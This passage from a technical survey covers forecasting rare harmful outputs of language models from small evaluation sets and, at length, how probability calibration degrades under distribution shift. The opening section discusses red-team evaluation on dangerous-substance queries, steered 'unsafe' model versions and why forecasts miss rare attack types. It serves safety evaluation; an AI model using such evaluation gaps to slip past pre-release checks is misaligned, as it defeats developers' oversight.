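Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.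 On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, on the assumption that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The queries about each substance were also fairly uniform, because one language model generated them all from the same kind of instruction. A small sample of them is probably more representative than a small sample of real user requests would be.

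Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

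They show that the error has three parts:

- Noise in the highest evaluation scores usually makes the forecast too high. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high than too low.
- Curvature matters because the true relationship may bend away from the line, in either direction.
- A rare kind of query may be missing from the evaluation set, which makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

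The rule of three applies to kinds of query as well as to failures. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries can easily miss a kind that makes up 0.1% of deployment queries, even though 10 million uses would include about 10,000 queries of that kind. Extrapolating from the queries in the set then gives little information about the risk of the missed kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its riskiest responses follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. But it requires a large training set that includes the rare kinds of query, or similar ones, so it can't help with a kind nobody has thought of.

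Angell and colleagues improve the first step of the method, estimating the probability of harm for each query. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in, because sampling enough answers was expensive. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by

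probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

If an answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. It needs access to the model's weights.

They also used a random 30% of a collection of 7,725 queries to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good results. This test was easier than the ones above because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the sample and consisted of rewordings of the same 309 requests. The rewordings also show how much a small sample can miss. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with one wording and 0.19 with another.

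A high forecast is a good reason to fix a problem before release, but a low forecast is weaker evidence that the risk is low, because results on real prompts suggest the method may understate the risk when queries are diverse.

### Estimating tail risk from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behavior without finding an input that causes it. The method starts with a specified distribution of inputs and a detector that flags catastrophic outputs. It treats the model and the detector as one network and approximates the distribution of activations at each layer from the approximation for the previous one. The last layer gives the estimated probability that the detector is triggered.

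For example, suppose the detector flags an output only if 20 internal quantities are all unusually large. If each is large for 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01 to the power of 20, or 10^(−40). Nobody could measure such a rate by sampling, but each 1% rate is easy to measure. However, if the 20 quantities tend to be large together, they are not independent, and the true probability could be as high as 1%.

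When the center published the proposal, its methods had not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on transformers with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs did better than extrapolating from activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

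*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that this comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because its search found no input that produced them. The activation method assumes that two parts of each activation are independent and tended to overestimate rare probabilities.

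Their own method also works with activations, but it breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six steps with a probability of 0.1 each. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method had the lowest error in two of the three models, with a near tie in the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older activation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough would probably prefer an overestimate.

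The Alignment Research Center's approach has its strongest results on networks with random weights. In May 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described the center's method for calculating a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. For rare events, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N samples. With the computation needed for a million samples, that would mean estimating a failure rate of one in 100 million, whereas a million trials without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below three in a million.

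The method relies on random weights and doesn't account for the structure that training creates. For one 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, the center would consider even matching ordinary sampling a major breakthrough. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the May results, lists another open problem in handling input distributions available only as samples. The requests users send to a deployed language model form such a distribution.

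## How a change of distribution breaks calibration that was exact at the source

A model whose population ECE is exactly zero at the source hospital can still be badly miscalibrated at another hospital, even if the source hospital has unlimited data. A calibrated score only has to match the average true rate among the cases that receive it, and a different mix of cases can have a different average.

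### Covariate shift

Take a model that gives a score of 0.7 to two kinds of patient in equal numbers. The true rate of illness is 0.9 in the first kind and 0.5 in the second, so 70% of these patients are ill and the score is perfectly calibrated. At another hospital the second kind makes up 80% of the patients with this score, while the risk of each kind stays the same. The frequency there is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

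The model now overstates the risk by 12 points. If the hospital saw only the second kind of patient, the model would overstate it by 20. In general, a new mix of cases can move the frequency of the outcome at a given score anywhere between the lowest and highest true rates among the cases with that score. More test data from the source doesn't narrow this range, because it depends on which cases the model gives the same score.

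The general formula uses the density ratio w(x), which is how much more common the input x is in deployment than at the source.

1. Each source case with input x counts w(x) times in deployment.
2. Among cases with score p, the number of ill patients is then proportional to E[wY | f(X) = p], and the number of all patients to E[w | f(X) = p]. Both expectations are over the source distribution.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives

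frequency at score p in deployment = E[wY | f(X) = p] / E[w | f(X) = p].

If the score 0.7 is equally common at both hospitals, w is 0.4 for the first kind of patient, whose share falls from 50% to 20%, and 1.6 for the second. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.58 and the denominator is 1.

Subtracting the source frequency gives a more revealing version:

change in frequency at score p = Cov(w, true rate | f(X) = p) / E[w | f(X) = p].

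Here the covariance is −0.12. Calibration suffers when the patients who become more common are riskier or safer than others with the same score.

If the score always equals the true rate, the true rate doesn't vary among cases with the same score, so w cannot covary with it and the model stays calibrated. This is why Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, can describe covariate shift as benign in principle. But *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that it can still hurt any classifier whose scores differ from the true rates, and calibration at the source doesn't show that a model's scores match them. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives an example in which the classifier is too simple to learn the true relationship, and adjusting it on source data gives a different result from adjusting it on labeled target data.

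### Label shift

Under label shift, even a model that outputs the true rate for every source input becomes miscalibrated. Suppose half of all source patients are ill, and 100 patients get a score of 0.8, of whom 80 are ill and 20 healthy. In deployment, only 10% of patients are ill. Ill patients are a fifth as common as before (0.1/0.5) and healthy ones 1.8 times as common (0.9/0.5), so the same score would go to 16 ill patients and 36 healthy ones. The fraction of patients with that score who are ill falls from 0.8 to 16/52, or about 0.31.

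Tasche gives the general correction, which follows from Bayes' rule:

corrected score = a × s / (a × s + b × (1 − s)),

where s is the original score, a is the new base rate divided by the old one, and b is the same ratio for the share of healthy patients. When the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the scores change as follows:

| Calibrated score at the source | Frequency in deployment | Overstatement |
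|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

The correction divides the odds of illness by nine at every score. In a simulation where the base rate rose from 0.5 to 0.8, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that the correction restored nearly perfect calibration, even when it used estimated base rates.

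The correction works this well only if the scores were calibrated at the source. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds stays the same size under label shift, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. For example, suppose the model predicts 0.9 where the source frequency is 0.8. If the correction lowers the prediction to 0.50, the true frequency is 0.31, so the error grows from 10 percentage points to 19. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, note that a standard method for adapting to label shift without retraining also assumes calibrated scores. Sun, Song and Hero therefore recalibrate on source data before correcting for the base rate. Their analysis requires every outcome to occur at the source.

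A hospital can partly test for label shift without any new labels. Under label shift with a new base rate q, the share of patients in each range of scores must equal q times that range's share among ill source patients plus (1 − q) times its share among healthy ones. If no value of q reproduces the observed shares, label shift alone can't explain the change. With new labels, the hospital can also check the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Tasche shows that label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, though a stable AUC doesn't prove label shift.

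The EuroSCORE data from the first section fail the test on scores. Patients who die have higher predicted risks on average than those who survive, so under pure label shift the average prediction should have fallen as deaths fell, but it rose.

### Why unlabeled inputs cannot reveal concept shift

Suppose a model is calibrated at one hospital, where it gives half the patients a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. A second hospital has the same mix of patients but uses a new treatment that may lower their risk. If the treatment has no effect, the model's ECE there is zero. If it halves every patient's risk, the true frequencies are 0.1 and 0.4 and the ECE is 0.25. The patient records and scores have the same distribution in both cases, so no monitoring method that uses only records and scores can distinguish them, however much data is available.

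Knowing the overall rate of illness would help the hospital notice the problem, but it wouldn't settle how to fix the scores. If 25% of patients are ill, all of these are possible:

| Effect of the treatment | Frequency at score 0.2 | Frequency at score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every risk | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Lowers everyone's odds by the same factor | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Helps only high-risk patients | 0.20 | 0.30 |

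Banks face this problem when they adjust predicted default rates for current loans, whose outcomes they don't yet know, to match an estimate of the overall default rate. Tasche shows that the adjustment has no unique solution unless the bank assumes a particular type of distribution shift.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on what the records contain. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example of two inputs that lead to different outcomes but look identical after compression. If only one of them occurs in deployment, the distribution of outcomes given the compressed input changes, even though the compressed inputs do not.

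The same can happen with the two kinds of patient who score 0.7. If the records distinguish them, the hospital can see that the second kind has become more common. If not, the drop from 0.70 to 0.58 is a concept shift that the records don't show. A hospital that monitors only the scores will miss the change either way, because a score of 0.7 is as common as before. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) names missing variables as one reason why concept shift is common in tabular data.

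### A bound that covers every kind of shift

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It limits how much the ECE can change, whatever the type of shift. The proof starts from another way of writing the ECE, which Gopalan and Hu give in their survey:

ECE = the largest value of E[b(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))] over all functions b between −1 and 1.

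The best b is 1 at scores that are too low and −1 at scores that are too high, which turns every signed error into an absolute one. The bound then takes three steps:

1. For any fixed b, the quantity inside the expectation lies between −1 and 1.
2. When the distribution changes, the average of such a quantity changes by at most twice the total variation distance.
3. Since this holds for every b, it also holds for the largest average. So

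|deployment ECE − source ECE| ≤ 2 × total variation distance.

Qiao proves a similar result for the distance from calibration, with a factor of 5 instead of 2.

The bound is useful when a small, known share of deployment cases comes from a different distribution. If that share is 1%, the total variation distance from the source is at most 0.01 and the ECE changes by at most 0.02, whatever the other distribution is.

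The factor of 2 can't be reduced much, if at all. Suppose a calibrated model gives every source case a score of 0.9. In deployment, cases that score 0 but always have the event replace the 10% of cases without the event. The distance between the source and deployment distributions is 0.1, so the limit is 0.20. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, just below that limit.

Most shifts harm calibration less than this, but they can still produce a large total variation distance. If one normally distributed feature moves by one standard deviation, the distance is 0.38 and the bound allows the ECE to change by up to 0.77. If ten independent features each move by half a standard deviation, the bound is 1.14, which is useless because the ECE can't exceed 1. A new scanner that leaves a recognizable mark on every image produces a distance of 1, even if the mark has no effect on the model's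 scores.

A tighter version of the bound compares only the pairs of scores and outcomes, since the ECE depends on nothing else. For the first section's hospitals A and B, where everyone gets a score of 0.1 and the rate of illness rises from 10% to 30%, this distance is 0.2. The bound is therefore 0.4, while the ECE actually changes by 0.2. But computing the distance requires outcomes from deployment, and anyone who has those can estimate the deployment ECE directly. Without outcomes, a classifier that separates source inputs from deployment inputs gives only a lower limit on the distance, and the bound needs an upper limit.

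### When the average true rate at each score stays the same

Many covariate shifts leave calibration intact. Dong and colleagues prove that the frequency at each score stays the same if and only if the average true rate at that score does, which they call the expectation consistency condition. In the covariance formula, this means the density ratio must be uncorrelated with the true rate among cases that share a score. This is much weaker than requiring the same mix of inputs. If a hospital receives twice as many high-scoring patients as before, but the mix of patients within each score is the same, the frequency at each score won't change.

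The changes within a score can also cancel. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the inputs center on −0.5 at the source and on 0.5 in deployment, but the score and the true rate depend only on the input's absolute value. The inputs −1 and 1 both get a score of 0.75 and have a true rate of 0.5, so the model overstates their rate by 25 points in both distributions. The condition therefore preserves existing errors as well as good calibration.

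In practice the condition can fail badly. Dong and colleagues calibrated image classifiers on source data and measured the ECE on both sides of a shift:

| Source | Deployment | Source ECE | Deployment ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two collections of digits | A third collection of digits | 1.5% | 16.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches | Photographs | 3.8% | 22.3% |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories | Sketches in the same categories | 1.5% | 55.8% |

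Part of the increase probably comes from inputs unlike any at the source, and source data can't determine the true rate for them.

Testing the condition requires estimating the true rate for every input. Dong and colleagues estimate it by adding a second output to the network and training it on source labels, then train the classifier to satisfy the estimated condition. But the second output can go wrong in deployment for the same reasons as the first. When a small network trained on other digits was tested on digits from street photographs, the method lowered its ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%. Calibrating the network with labels from the street photographs gave an ECE of 1.0%.

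### Multicalibration as protection against shift

The two kinds of patient who share a score of 0.7 cause no trouble if the model scores them separately. Multicalibration can force it to do so. In a general form of the definition, a model is multicalibrated over a class of weighting functions h if, at every score p,

E[h(X) × (Y − p) | f(X) = p] = 0 for every h in the class.

An ordinary group corresponds to a function that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. If the class includes one such function for each kind of patient, the model has to predict 0.9 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second, instead of 0.7 for both. It then stays calibrated when the mix of patients changes.

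The formula for covariate shift shows why this works more generally. If the class contains the density ratio w, then E[wY | f(X) = p] = p × E[w | f(X) = p], and the frequency in deployment is exactly p. Wu and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Kim and colleagues. *HappyMap* (2023) stresses the practical advantage that the developer needs no data from deployment. The developer cannot estimate the density ratio without such data, but the class may still contain it. For example, if a shift changes only the share of cases from each of 20 separate clinics, the density ratio is constant within each clinic, so a class that includes all weighted combinations of the clinics' indicator functions covers every such shift.

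Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove that the guarantee weakens gradually if the class contains only an approximation to the density ratio. For ECE the argument is short. Since Y − f(X) is never larger than 1 in size, replacing w with h changes the weighted error by at most the average distance between them:

deployment ECE ≤ source calibration error weighted by h + E[ |w(X) − h(X)| ].

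Ordinary calibration covers only the constant function h = 1, so the last term is twice the total variation distance between the two input distributions, and the inequality reduces to the earlier bound. A richer class of functions can make the last term much smaller.

The first term can be large when a group is rare in the source but common in deployment, as at the specialist clinic from the first section. Suppose the group makes up 2% of the source and 60% of the clinic's patients, so that w = 30 for its members. A multicalibration error of 0.005 allows an ECE of 0.005/0.02 = 0.25 within the group, which could contribute 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to the ECE at the clinic.

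A developer can't verify during training that the class contains the density ratio of a hospital that hasn't yet adopted the model. Adding groups makes the class more likely to contain it but takes more data. Ye and Li also find in simulations that finer groups can slightly worsen overall accuracy.

Groups based on inputs offer no protection against concept shift. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to weighting functions that also depend on the outcome, but then a multicalibrated model may not exist. For example, if a weighting function is the outcome itself, the model would have to predict every outcome perfectly. It is more realistic to use density ratios between known environments, such as several hospitals. This protects against shifts like those already seen between the hospitals, but a new treatment could change outcomes in a way that these ratios don't cover.

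### Reweighting source data and what it costs

Once a hospital has unlabeled inputs from deployment, it can estimate the density ratio and use it to correct the source data:

1. Train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from source inputs. Let d(x) be its probability that x comes from deployment.
2. Compute w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x)) × (number of source inputs / number of deployment inputs).
3. Count each labeled source case w(x) times when calculating the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin.

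*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) estimates weights with a classifier of this kind. In the example with the score of 0.7, the weights would be 0.4 and 1.6 and the weighted frequency would be 0.58, so the hospital could correct the score without new labels. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that if the density ratio is known, reweighted bins give approximate calibration in finite samples under covariate shift, for any distribution. If the ratio is estimated, the guarantee holds only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

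Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. A common measure of the loss is

effective sample size = m / (1 + χ²), where χ² = E[w²] − 1

is the chi-squared divergence between the two input distributions and m is the number of source cases. In the example, 1 + χ² is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.36, so 1,000 cases are worth about 735. If a normally distributed feature moves by μ standard deviations, 1 + χ² equals e^(μ²), which grows very fast:

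| Shift in standard deviations | 1 + χ² | Effective size of 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7,800 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | 180 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 1 |

With a shift of two standard deviations, 15 bins would each hold the equivalent of 12 cases. For independent features, the values of 1 + χ² multiply, so ten features that each shift by one standard deviation reduce the 10,000 cases to the equivalent of less than one.

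Better statistics can't always avoid this problem. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026), Pournaderi proves a lower limit for conformal prediction, a related technique that outputs a range meant to contain the outcome, say, 90% of the time. No rule that sets a threshold on a fixed score can keep the error in that percentage below order √((1 + χ²)/m) on every problem. In the paper's hard case, all deployment cases have the same input, which makes up a fraction 1/(1 + χ²) of the source, and only source cases with that input are informative. The same difficulty applies to calibration. If a clinic sees only a kind of patient that makes up 1% of the source, then χ² = 99, and only about 100 of 10,000 source cases are relevant.

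Some of the reduction in effective sample size may be unnecessary, because the weights also depend on features that don't affect the outcome. In another of Pournaderi's examples, the outcome depends on one feature and only a second, independent feature shifts, by 2.5 standard deviations. Full reweighting divides the effective sample size by more than 500, while leaving the second feature out of the weights preserves the full sample and introduces no error. But leaving out a feature that does affect the outcome can create a bias that more data won't remove.

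Reweighting also requires every kind of deployment input to occur at the source. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that when some inputs never occur there, the source distribution is compatible with any outcome rate for them, so the usual definition of concept shift also fails. If the classifier in step 1 separates source inputs from deployment inputs almost perfectly, the two sets may hardly overlap.

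Testing the assumption that outcome rates are unchanged requires labels from deployment. If reweighting predicts a frequency of 0.58 at scores near 0.7, a hospital can check this by following up 400 deployment patients with such scores, which estimates the frequency to within about 5 percentage points. An observed frequency of 0.57 would support the assumption, at least for these patients. A frequency of 0.45 would mean that the weights are wrong or the risks have changed, so the hospital should stop relying on reweighted source data for the other scores too.

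## How much calibration is lost under shift in practice

In theory, a shift can leave calibration intact or ruin it, so only measurements can show how much calibration is typically lost. Researchers usually measure ECE on source data and again on shifted data, and both measurements contain sampling noise. It helps to compare them with the noise level, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance, which is about 0.8 × √v × √(B/n) by the formula from the second section. The noise levels below use accuracy × (1 − accuracy) for v, or 0.25 where accuracy varies a lot, and assume B = 15 bins unless the researchers give another number. These choices for v overstate the noise somewhat, so a rise in ECE well above these levels is mostly real.

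### Corrupted images

The first large comparison of this kind came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on damaged copies of the test images. With 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five intensities each, this gave 80 shifted test sets per collection. The methods included:

- a single network with standard training
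- the same kind of network after temperature scaling on clean held-out images
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages many predictions
- an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points

All of these had similarly low ECEs when there was little damage. Across the 80 corrupted sets, they differed a lot:

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
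|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The noise level is at most 0.015 for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 0.007 for the 50,000 ImageNet ones. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the temperature-scaled network had an ECE of 0.022 or less, so it stayed roughly calibrated. On another quarter, its ECE was 0.18 or more, over ten times the noise level.

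Methods that were well calibrated on clean images were not reliably well calibrated on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but its median ECE on corrupted ImageNet images was more than twice the ensemble's. The best method also varied between tasks. When handwritten digits were strongly rotated or displaced, a Bayesian method had by far the best Brier scores, although it was the least accurate method on clean digits. Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get this method working on larger data sets.

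In one experiment, recalibrating on source data made calibration worse. Models predicted clicks on online ads in a data set of 37 million examples, and the shift replaced some categorical features with random values. The median ECE was 0.097 without recalibration and 0.113 with temperature scaling. The ensemble, at 0.100, was no better calibrated than a single network, although it had the best Brier score at most shift intensities.

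### Other hospitals, scanners and places

Results on artificial damage may not carry over to the changes that models meet in real use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. Four of the tasks were medical. For example, a model might learn from one brand of mammography scanner and then face images from others. The size of the shifted test sets varied enormously, and so does the noise level:

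| Task and shifted test set | Images in the shifted set | Noise level, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 85,054 | 0.005 |
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 25,000 | 0.010 |
| Retina photographs from another collection | 1,744 | 0.037 |
| Photographs of living things, new subgroups | 1,700 | 0.038 |
| Mammograms from one of the new scanners | 498 | 0.069 |

An ECE of 0.05 would be clear evidence of miscalibration on the tissue slides but little evidence of it on the 498 mammograms. Comparisons between recalibration methods are more reliable than the ECEs themselves, because the methods share the same test images and most of the upward bias.

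For single models under shift, every recalibration method worked better when some images unrelated to the task were added to the source data used for calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten source images, and labeled each as equally likely to belong to any class. With these images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shift.

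This might work because a network that confidently assigns a photograph of a texture to a class incurs a large loss on these labels. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it can reduce that loss only by lowering confidence on all images. This helps on shifted data, where networks tend to be overconfident, but makes the model underconfident on source data, where its confidence was about right. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several tasks, with lower ECE under shift and higher ECE on source data. The version with the lowest measured ECE on source data may therefore be the worse choice for deployment.

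Three other choices affected the results:

- **Starting from a large pretrained model.** Fine-tuned versions of such models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method followed. The advantage came from pretraining, since larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones.
- **Changing the training objective.** Without recalibration, a combination of two techniques that discourage extreme confidence gave the lowest ECE under shift on most tasks, and halved it on two of them. After recalibration, no training objective was consistently better than the standard one.
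- **Combining models.** Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single ones. For them, it was best to recalibrate each member on source data before averaging, and the texture images often made things worse.

The order of recalibration and averaging matters because an ensemble becomes less confident when its members disagree. Suppose two networks give a label a probability of 90% and a third gives it 5%. The average is 62%, although each network may be very confident. Networks usually disagree more on unfamiliar images, so the ensemble's confidence falls where it should. If its average confidence is too low at the source, recalibrating the finished ensemble there raises it. This improves calibration at the source but gives up some of the protection against shift, which matches what Roschewitz and colleagues observed.

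### Confidence trained on math and used elsewhere

Language models can learn to state their confidence in words, and developers often train this skill on math because the answers are easy to check. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two Cohere models this way, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. The models state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Reinforcement learning rewards the first for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second for matching whether the answer given is correct. All 30,000 training problems were in math and had numerical answers.

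They then measured the second confidence on new math problems and on questions from other fields, namely difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA) and factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA).

| Test set | Questions | Noise level | ECE, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | Accuracy, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 82% |
| GPQA | 198 | 0.11 | 0.093 | 0.025 | 58% |
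| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.111 | 57% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 0.01 | 0.296 | 0.399 | 5% |

The noise levels are calculated with each question counted once. The models answered each question 3 times, or 12 times for GPQA, which lowers the noise somewhat. Repeated answers lower it less than new questions would, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

The ECEs on math are no larger than noise alone could produce. They may also be slightly too low, because Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which version of each model to report. The larger model may have stayed well calibrated on science questions, though 198 questions are too few to rule out a calibration error of several percentage points. On TriviaQA, some of the loss of calibration is almost certainly real. On SimpleQA, the larger model's ECE is about 40 times the noise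 level, so sampling error is negligible.

The larger model was less confident on SimpleQA, which was harder, than on math. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence was between 80% and 84% on math and at most 45% on SimpleQA. Its average confidence therefore fell by at least 35 points, while its accuracy fell by 77 points.

Another method in the comparison asked for a confidence only before reasoning. In the 30B model, its ECE on math was 0.023, practically the same as in the table. However, the confidences hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On the other sets, the figures show a striking pattern:

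| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.804 |
| TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.804 |
| SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.805 |

This is what we would see if the model gave a confidence of about 0.805 for every question. On math, where its accuracy was 0.828, such a model would have an ECE of 0.023, which matches the reported value. It would look well calibrated there because its constant confidence was close to its accuracy, and its calibration error would grow as fast as its accuracy fell.

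Finlay and colleagues also trained versions with the two rewards swapped, so that each confidence was trained toward the target meant for the other. The swapped 7B model had a slightly lower ECE than the unswapped one on math (0.024 compared with 0.028) but a higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296), and it was also worse on the other two sets. A developer could not have predicted from the math results which version would be better calibrated elsewhere.

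### Recalibration moved to other questions and languages

Users who can't retrain a model can still recalibrate its confidence, and Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested how well such corrections travel. Their method needs no correct answers:

1. The model answers each calibration question twice.
2. The analyst records whether the two answers agree.
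3. A rising step function, fitted to these records, turns a confidence score into the estimated chance of agreement.
4. In use, the model answers once and the function converts its score.

The score can be the average probability of the tokens in the response, or a score learned from the model's activations. Zollo and colleagues fitted the function on one data set and tested it either on other questions from that set or on a different set. They did this separately for math (nine models, two data sets) and question answering (six models, three data sets). The table gives the average ECE.

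| Confidence | Math, same set | Math, other set | Question answering, same set | Question answering, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, not recalibrated | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Share of 100 further answers that agree | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

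The first row hardly changes, so the test questions were probably about equally hard in both comparisons. The increases in the next two rows therefore come from fitting the correction on the wrong data. With 600 test questions and 12 bins, the noise level is around 0.05, so most of the ECE on the same math set could be noise. If so, the increase in measured ECE understates the shift gap, because noise inflates small errors more than large ones.

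For math, recalibrating token probabilities on questions from the test data set more than halved the calibration error, but recalibrating on a different data set made the error worse than it was without recalibration. One likely reason is that the two sets differ in difficulty for some models. One DeepSeek model, for example, answered 87% of the questions correctly on one set and 46% on the other. A function fitted to questions on which the model's answers nearly always agree with each other will overstate the model's confidence on questions where they often differ. For question answering, recalibrating on a different data set lost much of the benefit, but the resulting confidences were still far better than the raw ones.

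Calibration held in the last row. Asking the model 100 more times measures agreement directly, so there is no fitted correction for a shift to spoil. But that is too many queries for most uses, and the ECE of 0.14 on factual questions shows that models often repeat the same wrong answer.

Shifts between languages harmed calibration less. Zollo and colleagues used math problems in eight languages, fitted the function on one group of languages, such as the Romance ones, and tested it on the rest. The average ECE was 0.135 for raw token probabilities, 0.081 after recalibration and 0.076 with the learned score. Recalibration still helped, although both lower figures are above the average of about 0.045 for math without a shift. That average also covers an easier data set, so it is only a rough baseline. With only 125 problems per language, noise probably accounts for much of the remaining error.

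### Changes to the model's settings

Calibration can also fail on the same inputs if a company runs the model with different settings from those used in the test. Changing the temperature is an obvious risk, since temperature scaling recalibrates a model by adjusting that same quantity. Suppose a calibrated model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the model now reports 0.94 for an answer that is right 80% of the time.

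Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied calibration under shift using conformal prediction, which here returns a set of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They measured how often the set included the right answer, rather than ECE. They tested eight small language models at four temperatures and three levels of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the main comparison, the deployed model used 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. They set the cutoff for including an answer using either these settings or one of the eleven other combinations.

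| Data set | Right answer included, same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, difficult multiple-choice questions | 90% | 64% | 51% |
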